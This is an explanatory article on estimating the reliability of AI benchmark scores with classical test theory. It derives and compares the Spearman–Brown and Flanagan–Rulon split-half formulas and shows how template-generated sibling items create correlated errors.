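# Spearman–Brown and Flanagan–Rulon reliability estimates for AI benchmarks built from shared templates

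## What does it mean for a model's benchmark score to be reliable?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run a language model on every item, calculate the share it got right, and compare that score with those of other models. The scores are reliable if the differences between models would stay largely the same on other items of the same kind. Psychologists and educational testers began developing the theory of reliability for human examinees in the early 1900s, and it carries over to AI with models in place of test-takers. The theory's Spearman–Brown and Flanagan–Rulon formulas estimate reliability from a single run of a test by comparing scores on two halves of the items. Both formulas were developed when people wrote test questions one by one, and they may give inaccurate estimates for benchmarks in which programs generate many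 closely similar items from a few templates.

### True scores and errors

If a model answers 412 of 500 questions correctly, nobody will dispute the count. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Understanding Reliability*, a teaching text for educational testers, accept that a count of right answers contains no error. As a measure of ability, though, the same number is uncertain, because a student of equal ability might have scored a little more or a little less. Classical test theory puts this in one line:

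observed score = true score + error

A test-taker's true score is the average they would get over many hypothetical repetitions of a test. The error is the difference between that average and their score on the one actual testing. Traub and Rowley imagine a student taking the same test a hundred times without learning anything or getting tired. The scores vary around an average of 19.3, which estimates the student's true score.

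A true score can be misleading, despite its name. If a benchmark's answers were in a model's training data, the model will score too high on every repetition, so its true score will also be too high, and the theory doesn't count the excess as error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, warns that a benchmark with a coefficient of 0.95 might be a very consistent measure of leaked training data. A reliability coefficient can't show whether a test measures the right thing, which is a question of validity.

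Unlike a person retaking a test, a model usually starts each run with no memory of the questions. But a model that always picks its most probable next word will give nearly the same answers to the same questions, so rerunning it shows almost nothing about error. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists other things that can vary: the format of the prompt, random sampling of the model's words, disagreement between the judges who mark open-ended answers, and the choice of items. A coding benchmark of 200 problems, for example, is one sample of the problems its makers could have used, and another sample would rank the models somewhat differently. Split-half methods detect error from the choice of items and from randomness in individual answers. They miss anything that raises or lowers a model's scores throughout a run, such as a prompt format that happens to suit it, because it affects both halves alike.

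The investigator has to decide what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, a chapter in the field's standard handbook, argue that no single choice is correct and that the true score changes with the choice. The choice can also change reliability greatly. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied benchmarks on which a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. When they ranked pairings of model and scaffold, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. When they ranked the underlying models, allowing that each could have been run with different scaffolds, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. They calculated that even an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10, because the number of scaffolds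 would still be small.

### From reliability to an error bar

Take a whole set of models and their scores on one benchmark. The scores differ partly because the models differ and partly by luck. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the two contributions add up when one expresses them as variances (a variance is the average squared distance from the mean):

observed variance = true variance + error variance

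Reliability is the true part as a share of the whole:

reliability = true variance ÷ observed variance

At 1, every difference between observed scores is a real difference between models. At 0, all of it is luck.

Nobody can observe true scores, so this ratio can't be computed directly. Estimating it requires a second test that is parallel to the first, meaning that every test-taker has the same true score and the same error variance on both. If the errors on the two tests are also independent, only the true scores can make the test scores rise and fall together, so the correlation between the tests equals the reliability of either one. Traub and Rowley illustrate this with 199 eighth-grade students. Two 30-question mathematics tests, designed to be interchangeable, correlated at 0.63, and one student went from 5 right answers on the first to 16 on the second. Two vocabulary tests given to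 the same students correlated at 0.86.

A coefficient of this kind has no units, which makes it hard to apply to a leaderboard. The standard error of measurement puts the same information back into points. It is the typical distance between an observed score and the true score:

standard error of measurement = spread of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The observed variance is 25, of which 22.5 is true variance and 2.5 is error variance. The standard error of a model's score is the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points either way. The gap between two models includes the errors of both, so its standard error is about 2.2 points if the errors are independent. Even with this seemingly high reliability, two models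 that score 2 points apart could easily change places on a fresh set of items.

### Why testers split one test in two

The most direct way to estimate reliability is to build a second full-length test to the same specification, give both to everyone, and correlate the scores. Lee and Harris note that testers seldom do this because it doubles the testing time and requires a second form. For models, the extra running time may be tolerable, but someone must still produce a second benchmark that matches the first in content and difficulty.

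Splitting a benchmark in half gives two measurements from a single run. A researcher might put the odd-numbered items in one half and the even-numbered items in the other, score each model on both halves, and correlate the two scores across models. Lee and Harris call this a somewhat contrived kind of repetition. As with two separate tests, if the halves are parallel and their errors are independent, only the true scores can make the halves correlate.

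The result, however, describes a test of half the length. Suppose that the benchmark in the last example has 200 items and reports the percentage correct. A model's true percentage is the same on either half of 100 items, so the true variance is still 22.5. Luck averages out over fewer items, so the error variance doubles from 2.5 to 5. The reliability of a half is then 22.5 ÷ 27.5, or 0.82, which is the split-half correlation a researcher would expect to find. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this figure to 0.90, the reliability of the full benchmark that people use. The conversion is accurate only to the extent that the halves are parallel and have independent errors.

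### A benchmark is reliable for a particular set of models

The ratio of true to observed variance depends on the models tested as well as the items, because the true variance comes from differences between the models. Traub and Rowley say that reliability is a property of scores, not of the test itself. They describe a teacher who gives the same test every year and keeps getting better at teaching. As the students' scores bunch near the top, the differences between them shrink, and the reliability coefficient falls each year although the test has not changed.

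Some AI benchmarks have very high reliability coefficients. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) used the results of 591 language models on three well-known tests: HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a passage; Winogrande, in which it works out what an ambiguous word refers to; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each test has far more items than a human intelligence test, and the aim was to cut each to about 60. The shortened tests remained reliable. Coefficient omega, an estimate that allows some items to reflect the common ability more strongly than others, was 0.96 for the short Winogrande and 0.99 for the other two.

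The short forms correlated with the full versions at about 0.90, which is lower than the omegas imply. Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of at least 0.96, should correlate at about 0.96 or higher. The relation between the two sets of scores may be curved, since selected items can be easier or harder than the rest, or the short forms may measure something slightly narrower. In either case, the very high omegas did not guarantee an equally close match with the full versions.

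The 591 models also probably date from June 2024 or earlier, since *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, an earlier paper from the same research group, used a sample of the same size and reached its journal that month. That paper notes that the models differed greatly in capacity. A sample ranging from weak to strong models is close to ideal for producing a high reliability.

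If the models in the earlier example were more closely matched, with true scores spread by only 1.5 points, the true variance would be 2.25. With the error variance still at 2.5, the observed variance would be 4.75 and the reliability would be 2.25 ÷ 4.75, or 0.47, compared with 0.90 for the wider set. The standard error of measurement is about 1.6 points in both cases, which is why Lee and Harris describe it as relatively insensitive to the group tested. Winogrande's reliability would likewise fall from 0.96 to about 0.49 among models whose true scores were a fifth as spread out, if the error variance stayed the same.

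Keeping the error variance fixed is a simplification, because it changes as models approach a perfect score. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that items every leading model answers correctly don't help show which of those models is better. A benchmark can therefore have high reliability across all models but very low reliability among the leading ones.

This problem has appeared in recent studies of real models. *Response drift across frontier large language models*, a 2026 comparison of ten models, found that eight scored near the top of its scale and were statistically equivalent within 5 points. Their ranks kept changing when the data were resampled, although the same two models took the first two places every time. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. It applied ten tests for social bias to ten frontier models, found that many of the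 scores were too noisy to rank the models, and then added six weaker models. Split-half reliability rose for the tests whose scores were interpretable, as one would expect if the frontier models had been too alike. Two other tests had negative reliabilities with and without the extra models, so a lack of spread could not fully explain the low reliability. The different tests also still ranked the models differently after the weaker ones were added, but this is a separate matter from the consistency of each test.

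The same dependence also appears when a model marks answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a reliability coefficient of 0.522 for an AI judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. The judge's coefficient came almost entirely from the answers being marked, so it did not measure the reliability of the judge itself.

The number of models also overstates the precision of a reliability estimate when many of the models are related. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and many of the entries were modified copies or blends of a few base models. A reliability estimate computed on such entries describes that group of related models and may not hold for six competing systems from six companies.

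### Templates and sibling items

A template is a fixed question pattern with slots, which a program fills with different values to make many items. Here is an invented one:

[Name] buys [a] boxes of [b] pencils and gives away [c] pencils. How many pencils does [name] have left?

Three fillings give three items:

- Mara buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9 pencils. How many pencils does Mara have left? (39)
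- Tomas buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many pencils does Tomas have left? (41)
- Ines buys 3 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 30 pencils. How many pencils does Ines have left? (42)

These are sibling items, and the program could quickly generate ten thousand more. This appeals to benchmark builders because longer tests are more reliable. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter, a single right-or-wrong answer has a reliability of only about 0.09, but by the Spearman–Brown formula a hundred such answers together reach about 0.91. However, that calculation treats each item as independent evidence. A model that skips the multiplication and subtracts 9 from 12 will probably get the Tomas and Ines items wrong too, and those mistakes add little information to the first. Testers call such agreement correlated errors when it goes beyond what the measured ability explains.

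When both halves of a split contain items from every template, their scores correlate partly because the models differ in general ability and partly because each model does unusually well or badly on the same templates in both halves. Whether this second effect should count toward reliability depends on what would change if the benchmark were repeated. If only the numbers would change, we can reasonably treat a model's knack for pencil problems as part of its true score. But conclusions about arithmetic have to hold for new templates too, so for that purpose the knack is error.

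Most people who quote an arithmetic score mean the second thing. They need to know which of Spearman–Brown's assumptions items from the same template violate, and how much the estimate changes under the Flanagan–Rulon formula, which lets the two halves differ in error variance but still requires their errors to be independent. It is at least as important for them to know how far the shared templates push the estimate from the reliability of a benchmark with new templates.

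## What does the Spearman–Brown formula assume?

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula in 1910. If r is the correlation between scores on two halves of a test, then

reliability of the whole test = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the two halves of a benchmark have equal true scores, equal error variances and independent errors. Under these assumptions, it follows algebraically from the definitions of true score and error.

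### The derivation for two halves

Suppose a model gets X₁ items right on the first half of a benchmark and X₂ on the second. Each score is a true score plus an error, so X₁ = T₁ + E₁ and X₂ = T₂ + E₂. The reliability of the total score, X₁ + X₂, is the variance of T₁ + T₂ across models divided by the variance of X₁ + X₂.

The assumption of equal true scores gives the top of this fraction. If every model has the same true score T on both halves, its true score on the whole is 2T. Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so

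true variance of the whole = 4 × variance of T

For the bottom of the fraction, suppose that the errors on the two halves also have the same variance. The observed scores on the halves then share a single variance, V, and by the definition of a correlation their covariance is rV. The variance of a sum is the two separate variances plus twice the covariance:

observed variance of the whole = V + V + 2rV = 2V(1 + r)

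That leaves the variance of T, which nobody can observe. The covariance between T + E₁ and T + E₂ is made up of the variance of T, the covariance of T with each error, and the covariance of the two errors. Classical test theory defines error so that it doesn't vary with the true score, which removes the middle terms. If the two errors are also independent of each other, the last term is zero as well, and the variance of T equals rV. Therefore

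reliability = 4rV ÷ 2V(1 + r) = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

If two halves of a benchmark each have a true variance of 16 and an error variance of 4, and their errors are uncorrelated, the halves correlate at 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.89. This is correct because the whole benchmark has a true variance of 64 and an error variance of 8, and 64 ÷ 72 is 0.89. If the errors instead have a covariance of 1, models that score too high on one half tend to score too high on the other. The split-half correlation then rises to 17 ÷ 20, or 0.85, and the formula gives 0.92. But the actual reliability falls to 64 ÷ 74, or 0.86, because positively correlated errors cancel less in the total.

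Two halves supply only one covariance, and the investigator can't tell from it how much comes from true scores and how much from shared error. The assumption of independent errors therefore has to be justified on other grounds. Spearman wrote in 1904, before the formula existed, that finding the true correlation between two traits requires "two or more independent series of observations" of each. The passage is quoted in Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*.

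### Lengthening a test by any factor

The same reasoning works for any number of parts. If one part has reliability ρ, then joining n parallel parts with independent errors multiplies the true variance by n² and the error variance only by n. The reliability of the longer test is

ρₙ = nρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 2, this is the split-half formula again. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80, which rises to 0.89 at 100 items and 0.94 at 200. n can also be less than 1. Cutting the same benchmark to 25 items (n = 0.5) would lower its reliability to 0.67.

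Solving the formula for n gives how many times longer a test must be to reach a target reliability. Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.99 requires lengthening a 50-item test 24.75 times, to about 1,240 items. If the added items came from the same templates as the existing ones, reliability would rise by less than that.

The formula can also be used with parts other than questions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to AI judges, using the average rank correlation between one judge and each of the others to project the reliability of a panel of five. This assumes that the judges are interchangeable. Because they came from different companies, the paper presents the assumption as approximate and the projection as an upper-bound estimate.

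### Four ways in which halves can match

Psychometricians distinguish several degrees of similarity between two measurements. In the equations of Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, their second article on coefficient alpha, and of Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, the degrees differ in how the true score on one half relates to the true score on the other:

- parallel: T₂ = T₁, with equal error variances
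- tau-equivalent: T₂ = T₁, with error variances that may differ
- essentially tau-equivalent: T₂ = T₁ + b, with error variances that may differ
- congeneric: T₂ = aT₁ + b, with error variances that may differ

The constants a and b are the same for every model. The table gives an example of each. In every example, the first half has a true variance of 16 and an error variance of 4. Two of the models, with true scores of 64 and 60 on the first half, illustrate the effect on individual scores.

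| Type of halves | True scores of the two models on the second half | Error variance of the second half | Split-half correlation | Spearman–Brown estimate | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 64 and 60 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Tau-equivalent | 64 and 60 | 16 | 0.632 | 0.775 | 0.762 |
| Essentially tau-equivalent (b = −5) | 59 and 55 | 16 | 0.632 | 0.775 | 0.762 |
| Congeneric (a = 0.5, b = 30) | 62 and 60 | 4 | 0.632 | 0.775 | 0.818 |

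The two halves of a benchmark can differ in average difficulty without changing the Spearman–Brown estimate, as long as the difference is the same for all models. For example, the second half could be five points harder for every model, because subtracting a constant from every score on that half doesn't change the variances or covariances.

The Spearman–Brown formula is somewhat inaccurate when the two halves have unequal error variances. If the second half has four times as much error variance as the first, for example, the formula overstates reliability by 0.013. Flanagan's coefficient would give the correct value of 0.762 here. Warrens (2015), in *A comparison of reliability coefficients for psychometric tests*, lists it alongside Spearman–Brown as a standard tool for tests in two parts.

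In the congeneric example, the second half spreads the models out half as much as the first, and the formula understates reliability by 0.043. The formula can also overstate reliability. If the error variance of the second half were 1 instead of 4, the halves would correlate at 0.80 and the formula would give 0.889, while the true reliability would be 0.878. A correlation of 0.632 is compatible with at least three reliabilities, including the 0.775 that would be correct for parallel halves.

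Benchmarks are likely to depart from the stricter types. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes a common pattern in which a few items separate the leading models and most are too easy to, which makes the items congeneric at best. Sijtsma and Pfadt add that right-or-wrong items of unequal difficulty can't be essentially tau-equivalent. An easier item would have to raise every model's chance of success by the same amount, and a model that already gets nearly every item right has no room for that increase. Large halves are usually better matched than single items, because a random split tends to put similar numbers of easy, hard and uninformative items on each side.

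An investigator can partly check whether the halves are parallel. Parallel halves should have equal observed variances, and under Widaman and Revelle's definition they must also correlate equally with any outside measure, such as another benchmark.

The definitions include no such check for correlated errors, because all four types, as psychometricians usually state them, assume independent errors. Widaman and Revelle specify mutually uncorrelated errors for the whole family, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's congeneric model has independent errors too. Replacing parallel halves with congeneric ones therefore relaxes the other assumptions but keeps independent errors, the assumption that sibling items put most at risk.

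### Does a shared influence count as error?

Sijtsma and Pfadt would dispute that last point. They argue that in classical test theory, the true score includes every systematic influence on a score, whether or not the tester wanted to measure it. Their example is a maze task meant to measure planning in an intelligence test. Children with better hand–eye coordination also do better on the task every time it is repeated, so coordination is part of the true score. On this view, errors are uncorrelated by construction, and anyone who adds correlated errors to the model is using a different theory with a different definition of reliability.

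Other psychometricians, whose arguments Sijtsma and Pfadt discuss, want reliability to reflect only the trait the test is meant to measure. They treat other influences that affect several items, such as a wish to give socially acceptable answers, as sources of correlated error.

Both definitions are consistent, as Sijtsma and Pfadt accept, but theirs has the odd consequence that a split-half estimate can be far too low. They imagine adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar level. The total has a reliability near 1 because all three would come out much the same on a second measurement, but coefficient alpha is close to 0 because they are almost unrelated to each other. Similarly, a language model that always picks its most probable next word gives nearly the same answers on every run, but its scores on two halves of a benchmark can differ. If reliability means only that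 the same questions would produce the same scores, a split-half estimate for such models will be too low.

Few people read a benchmark score that narrowly. When the score is used to draw conclusions about arithmetic in general, a model's particular skill with one template still counts as error, and all items built from that template share it. The choice of definition doesn't affect the calculation, but it determines which reliability the result should be judged against.

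### Random items in place of parallel ones

Real test items are never exactly parallel, yet textbooks have long recommended the general Spearman–Brown formula for predicting how reliable a longer test would be. Ellis (2023) proved in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* that the formula can also hold under a weaker assumption than parallel items.

His proof assumes an infinitely large pool of items, from which a tester draws independently and at random. It also assumes that the errors on different items are independent given the true scores, and that the scores have finite variances, as right-or-wrong marks always do. The items can differ in difficulty and error variance, and they can require any number of abilities.

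Under these conditions, the reliability of the test approaches 1 as the number of items grows, provided that models differ in their average true score over the whole pool. It does so at the Spearman–Brown rate. More exactly, if one uses the formula to step a test of n items back down to a single item, the result settles at a fixed value as n increases:

variance of pool-wide true scores ÷ (that variance + average error variance of an item)

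By the law of large numbers, each model's average true score on the chosen items approaches its average over the pool as the test gets longer. The items' average error variance also approaches the pool's average, so the error variance of a model's mean score falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items. Random sampling thus gradually produces the two properties that parallel parts guarantee at every length.

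Ellis illustrates this with three classes of item, A, B and C. Their error variances are 3, 6 and 9, and each has a true variance of 1. A test of one A and two Cs has an average error variance of 7 per item, so its reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 7/3), or 0.30. Across all possible draws, the median reliability is 0.14 for one item and 0.33 for three, exactly as the formula predicts. The formula is less accurate for the means. It predicts 0.37 from the one-item mean, but the three-item mean is 0.34.

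The proof concerns long tests, so Ellis used simulations to see how the formula performs on short ones. He generated pools of 1,000 items that measured one, two or five unrelated abilities, with each item depending on only one of them. From each pool he drew 1,000 random tests, lengthened them five items at a time up to 50 items, and calculated the average reliability at each length. He then checked how well the formula predicted the average at one length from the average at another.

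With a single ability, the predictions were off by at most 0.02. He also designed some awkward single-ability pools, some with two levels of difficulty and others with ten distinct items, and there the error was at most 0.012. With five abilities, the largest error in each pool was between 0.03 and 0.12. The short tests were more reliable than the formula allowed for, so its predictions for longer tests were too high.

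This happens because a short test measures its own chance mixture of abilities. If six of its ten items depend on the same ability, models that are strong in that ability will consistently score higher, and the resulting score differences count as true variance for that test. As the test grows, its mixture approaches that of the pool and this extra variance disappears. Ellis shows that the true variance of a random test is, on average, at least as large as the variance of pool-wide true scores.

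Tests of the same length also vary in reliability around their average. In the single-ability pools, the standard deviation was typically 0.034 at 10 items and 0.004 at 50, but the largest was 0.131. A developer with one short benchmark can't know whether its reliability is typical of the pool.

### Why a few templates are not a random sample

The proof requires every item to be sampled independently from the pool the tester wants to draw conclusions about. A generated benchmark does not necessarily meet this requirement just because the program fills the slots with random values.

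Suppose the pool is all school arithmetic problems, and that they come from 10,000 equally common templates. A thousand items drawn independently would come from about 950 different templates. If a developer instead writes ten templates and fills each one a hundred times, the thousand items come from only ten. Including the pencil problem among the ten then guarantees 99 more pencil problems. In Ellis's example with classes A, B and C, however, the tester draws the class afresh for every item.

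Generating more siblings doesn't bring the benchmark's mixture of templates closer to the pool's. A model that is unusually good at three of the ten templates will still be unusually good at those three when the benchmark has 100,000 items. By the law of large numbers, adding items averages out the variation between slot values, but not the variation between templates, because there are still only ten of them.

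One of two ways to make the proof apply again is to shrink the pool to everything the ten templates can produce. If the program picks both the template and the values at random, the items are a random sample of that pool. Reliability then approaches 1 as the number of items grows, but the conclusion covers only those ten templates.

The other is to keep the wider pool and treat each template's whole block of items as one long item. If the developer chose the templates independently and more or less at random, lengthening the test means adding templates, and the starting length is 10 instead of 1,000. That is short by the standards of Ellis's simulations, and if the templates call on several skills, the formula will probably overestimate the reliability of a longer test.

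Under either approach, the proof doesn't cover how to find the reliability that goes into the formula. Ellis assumes that the tester already knows it. If correlated errors have inflated a split-half correlation, random sampling of items won't remove the inflation.

### Repeated answers from one model

Halves are parallel by construction when a model is asked the same question 20 times with an identical prompt, random sampling of its words and a fresh conversation each time. As long as the provider doesn't change the model in between, every answer has the same probability of being right, and the answers are independent of each other. Any ten answers therefore have the same true score and error variance as the other ten. If the probability is 0.7, the share of right answers in each set of ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

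Repeated answers also make it possible to tell a model's particular weakness on a question from bad luck. The Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the two look the same when the model answers each question only once.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used this kind of splitting in *The Illusion of Robustness* to study how irrelevant text affects language models. They put long strings of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and tested eight models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but some questions became much harder for a model and others much easier. Each model answered every question 20 times without the nonsense text and 20 times with it, twice with each of ten different texts.

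To test whether the changes were more than noise, the researchers randomly split both sets of answers in half. Within each half, they subtracted each question's share of right answers without nonsense from its share with nonsense. For each model, they then correlated the changes in one half with those in the other across questions, and averaged the correlations over 200 random splits.

| Benchmark | Content | Mean split-half correlation | Range across the eight models |
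|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.87 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.62 | 0.22 to 0.89 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | very difficult expert questions | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Since each half contained only half of the answers, Zhang and colleagues used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full set from the correlation between the halves. On MMLU-Pro, the estimate was at least 0.75 for every model. They call the values on the other benchmarks comparable, but this overstates the reliability for some models. The lowest correlation on GPQA, 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b, gives an estimate of 0.36.

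The reliabilities helped them interpret another result. On MMLU-Pro, the questions that the nonsense text affected in one model were unrelated to those it affected in another (average correlation 0.00). Noise can hide a real correlation, but with reliabilities of 0.75 or more, a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or higher, so the models really did differ in which questions were affected.

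Even this design is not fully parallel. The answers without nonsense text are pure repeats, but the two answers that follow the same text are like sibling items. If a text happens to make a model do worse on a certain question, it will affect both answers, and a random split into tens puts them in different halves slightly more than half the time. This shared effect doesn't matter for conclusions about those ten texts, but it is a small correlated error in conclusions about nonsense text in general, for which ten texts are also a small sample.

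These coefficients also treat questions as the things being measured and repeated answers as the test items, whereas the reliability of a leaderboard treats models as the things being measured and questions as the items. A high value means that the researchers would find the same questions affected if they ran the same model again. It doesn't show whether the models would keep their ranks on new questions.

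*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports both kinds of coefficient for a questionnaire that measures traits such as deference and boldness in language models. Scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher, which the paper attributes to each model answering consistently and distinguishes from evidence about new models. Splitting the questionnaire into odd and even items and applying the Spearman–Brown formula gave reliabilities from 0.927 to 0.995. The researchers had used the first half of the runs to select the items, so they recalculated the coefficients on the remaining runs and obtained 0.927 to 0.994. The selection had therefore not inflated the estimates. But the items were worded the same way in every run, so any agreement between items due to similar wording would have raised both sets of figures equally.

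## How much does the Flanagan–Rulon formula change the estimate?

For a large benchmark split at random, switching from Spearman–Brown to Flanagan–Rulon usually lowers the reliability estimate by less than 0.01. The drop is bigger when the models' scores vary much more on one half than on the other. But a big drop often means that the Flanagan–Rulon formula's assumptions have failed, in which case its estimate may be worse than Spearman–Brown's.

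### One formula with several names

Phillip Rulon published the formula in 1939 and credited it to John Flanagan. It compares the difference between a model's two half-scores with their total:

reliability = 1 − variance of (X₁ − X₂) ÷ variance of (X₁ + X₂)

If a model has the same true score on both halves, subtracting one half-score from the other removes the true score and leaves E₁ − E₂. When the errors are independent, E₁ − E₂ has the same variance as E₁ + E₂, which is the error in the total score. The fraction in the formula is therefore the share of observed variance due to error. The two error variances need not be equal, and a constant difference in difficulty again has no effect, so essentially tau-equivalent halves with independent errors are enough.

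Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of the half-scores and C their covariance. The total has a variance of V₁ + V₂ + 2C and the difference has a variance of V₁ + V₂ − 2C, so the formula becomes

reliability = 4C ÷ (V₁ + V₂ + 2C)

Cronbach's *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* (1951) showed that several split-half formulas then in use were equivalent to the Flanagan–Rulon formula. Guttman's split-half coefficient, which statistical software often prints, is 2 × (1 − (V₁ + V₂) ÷ total variance). The part in the outer brackets equals 2C ÷ total variance, so doubling it gives the Flanagan–Rulon estimate, 4C ÷ total variance. Coefficient alpha for a test in n parts multiplies the corresponding bracket by n ÷ (n − 1), which equals 2 when there are two parts, so it also gives the same estimate.

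The Spearman–Brown formula differs from it in a single term. With s₁ and s₂ as the standard deviations of the half-scores, the two are

Spearman–Brown = 2C ÷ (s₁s₂ + C)

Flanagan–Rulon = 2C ÷ ((V₁ + V₂)/2 + C)

Eisinga, te Grotenhuis and Pelzer (2012) point out in *The reliability of a two-item scale* that Spearman–Brown uses the geometric mean of the two halves' variances, while Flanagan–Rulon uses the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so when the halves correlate positively, Flanagan–Rulon never exceeds Spearman–Brown, and the two agree only when the halves have equal standard deviations.

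Dividing the top and bottom of the second formula by s₁s₂ gives a version that needs only the split-half correlation r and the ratio of the standard deviations, k = s₁ ÷ s₂:

Flanagan–Rulon = 2r ÷ (g + r), where g = (k + 1/k) ÷ 2

When k is 1, g is also 1 and the formula turns into Spearman–Brown. The table gives the estimates for three correlations.

| Split-half correlation | k = 1 (same as Spearman–Brown) | k = 1.1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
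|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.571 |
| 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.850 | 0.780 |
| 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.934 | 0.864 |

For a given k, the gap between the two estimates widens as r rises, reaching a maximum of ((k − 1) ÷ (k + 1))² at r = 1. The estimates therefore differ by at most about 0.002 when the standard deviations differ by 10%, 0.017 at 30%, and 0.040 at 50%.

Warrens derived looser limits of 0.034 and 0.077 for the last two cases, and tighter ones for halves that correlate at 0.50 or more. One of the tighter limits, 0.0110 for a difference of up to 30%, appears to be a mistake, because his formula gives 0.0226 and the actual gap at r = 0.50 is already 0.015.

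### The 0.9-to-1.1 rule

Cronbach preferred the Flanagan–Rulon family because its formulas "involve no assumptions contradictory to the data". Standard deviations of 10 and 15, for example, contradict the Spearman–Brown assumption that the halves are parallel. But he calculated that the choice of formula makes little difference when the ratio of the standard deviations is between 0.9 and 1.1. Richard Charter repeated the warning about unequal halves in 1996, and by 2001 he was arguing that testers should stop using Spearman–Brown to estimate split-half reliability.

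Walker (2006), in *A Comparison of the Spearman-Brown and Flanagan-Rulon Formulas for Split Half Reliability*, asked whether testers could relax the 0.9-to-1.1 rule. He calculated both coefficients for ratios from 1.0 to 2.0 and correlations from 0.05 to 1.00. At a ratio of 1.1, Spearman–Brown was at most 0.4% higher than Flanagan–Rulon. At 1.2, the excess reached 1% when the correlation fell to 0.70, and Walker considered Spearman–Brown unacceptable from that point. Spearman–Brown gives 0.824 there and Flanagan–Rulon gives 0.816, a difference that few benchmark users would notice.

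He also applied both formulas to published results from the Musical Aptitude Profile test. Its 11 pairs of halves had ratios between 0.949 and 1.141. The two estimates differed by at most 0.004, when Spearman–Brown gave 0.880 and Flanagan–Rulon gave 0.876.

As the correlation between the two halves falls, Spearman–Brown's excess over Flanagan–Rulon grows as a percentage but shrinks in absolute terms. Walker's conclusion that the overestimation gets worse is therefore true only of the percentage. When one half's standard deviation is 1.5 times the other's, the absolute gap is 0.040 at a correlation of 1.00, 0.037 at 0.60 and 0.007 at 0.05.

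A more serious problem is that he treats Flanagan–Rulon as the more accurate formula whenever the ratio falls outside the permitted range. His table includes two halves that correlate perfectly, although one has twice the standard deviation of the other. Spearman–Brown gives 1.000 for them and Flanagan–Rulon gives 0.889. If errors are independent, the halves can correlate perfectly only if they contain no error, so the reliability must be 1. Spearman–Brown is therefore correct here, and Flanagan–Rulon is too low by 0.111.

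### What a difference in spread can mean

Two halves can have unequal standard deviations because one contains more error or because their true scores are on different scales. Flanagan–Rulon allows for unequal error but not for a difference in scale. The data limit how much of the difference in standard deviations can be due to error.

When halves are tau-equivalent, they have the same true variance, and it equals their covariance. The observed variance of each half has to be at least that large, since error can only add to it. For the half with the smaller spread, this means that s₂² can't be less than r × s₁s₂, so k can't be more than 1/r. Putting k = 1/r into both formulas gives the largest drop that tau-equivalent halves permit:

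largest drop = 2r(1 − r)² ÷ ((1 + r)(1 + 3r²))

If the two halves are tau-equivalent, the Flanagan–Rulon estimate is lower than the Spearman–Brown estimate by at most 0.095 for a split-half correlation of 0.50, 0.012 for 0.80 and 0.0007 for 0.95. The drop is this large only if one half contains no error. If the halves correlate at 0.80 and one has twice the error variance of the other, the drop is 0.001.

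Most of the large drops in the table above are therefore not valid corrections. At r = 0.80, the standard deviations of tau-equivalent halves can have a ratio of at most 1.25, so the columns for 1.5 and 2 describe halves whose true scores differ in scale. In Walker's table, 47 of the 120 combinations with unequal standard deviations also describe such halves.

For halves on different scales, Flanagan–Rulon is always too low if the errors are independent. Suppose two congeneric halves each have a reliability of 0.80, and the standard deviation of scores on the first is 1.5 times that on the second. If the observed variances are 2.25 and 1, the true variances are 1.8 and 0.8 and the covariance is 1.2. The total then has a true variance of 5.0 and an observed variance of 5.65, so its reliability is 0.885. Spearman–Brown gives 0.889 and Flanagan–Rulon gives 0.850. When the halves are equally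 reliable, as here, the Flanagan–Rulon error is (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r) times as large as the Spearman–Brown error, or nine times as large at r = 0.80.

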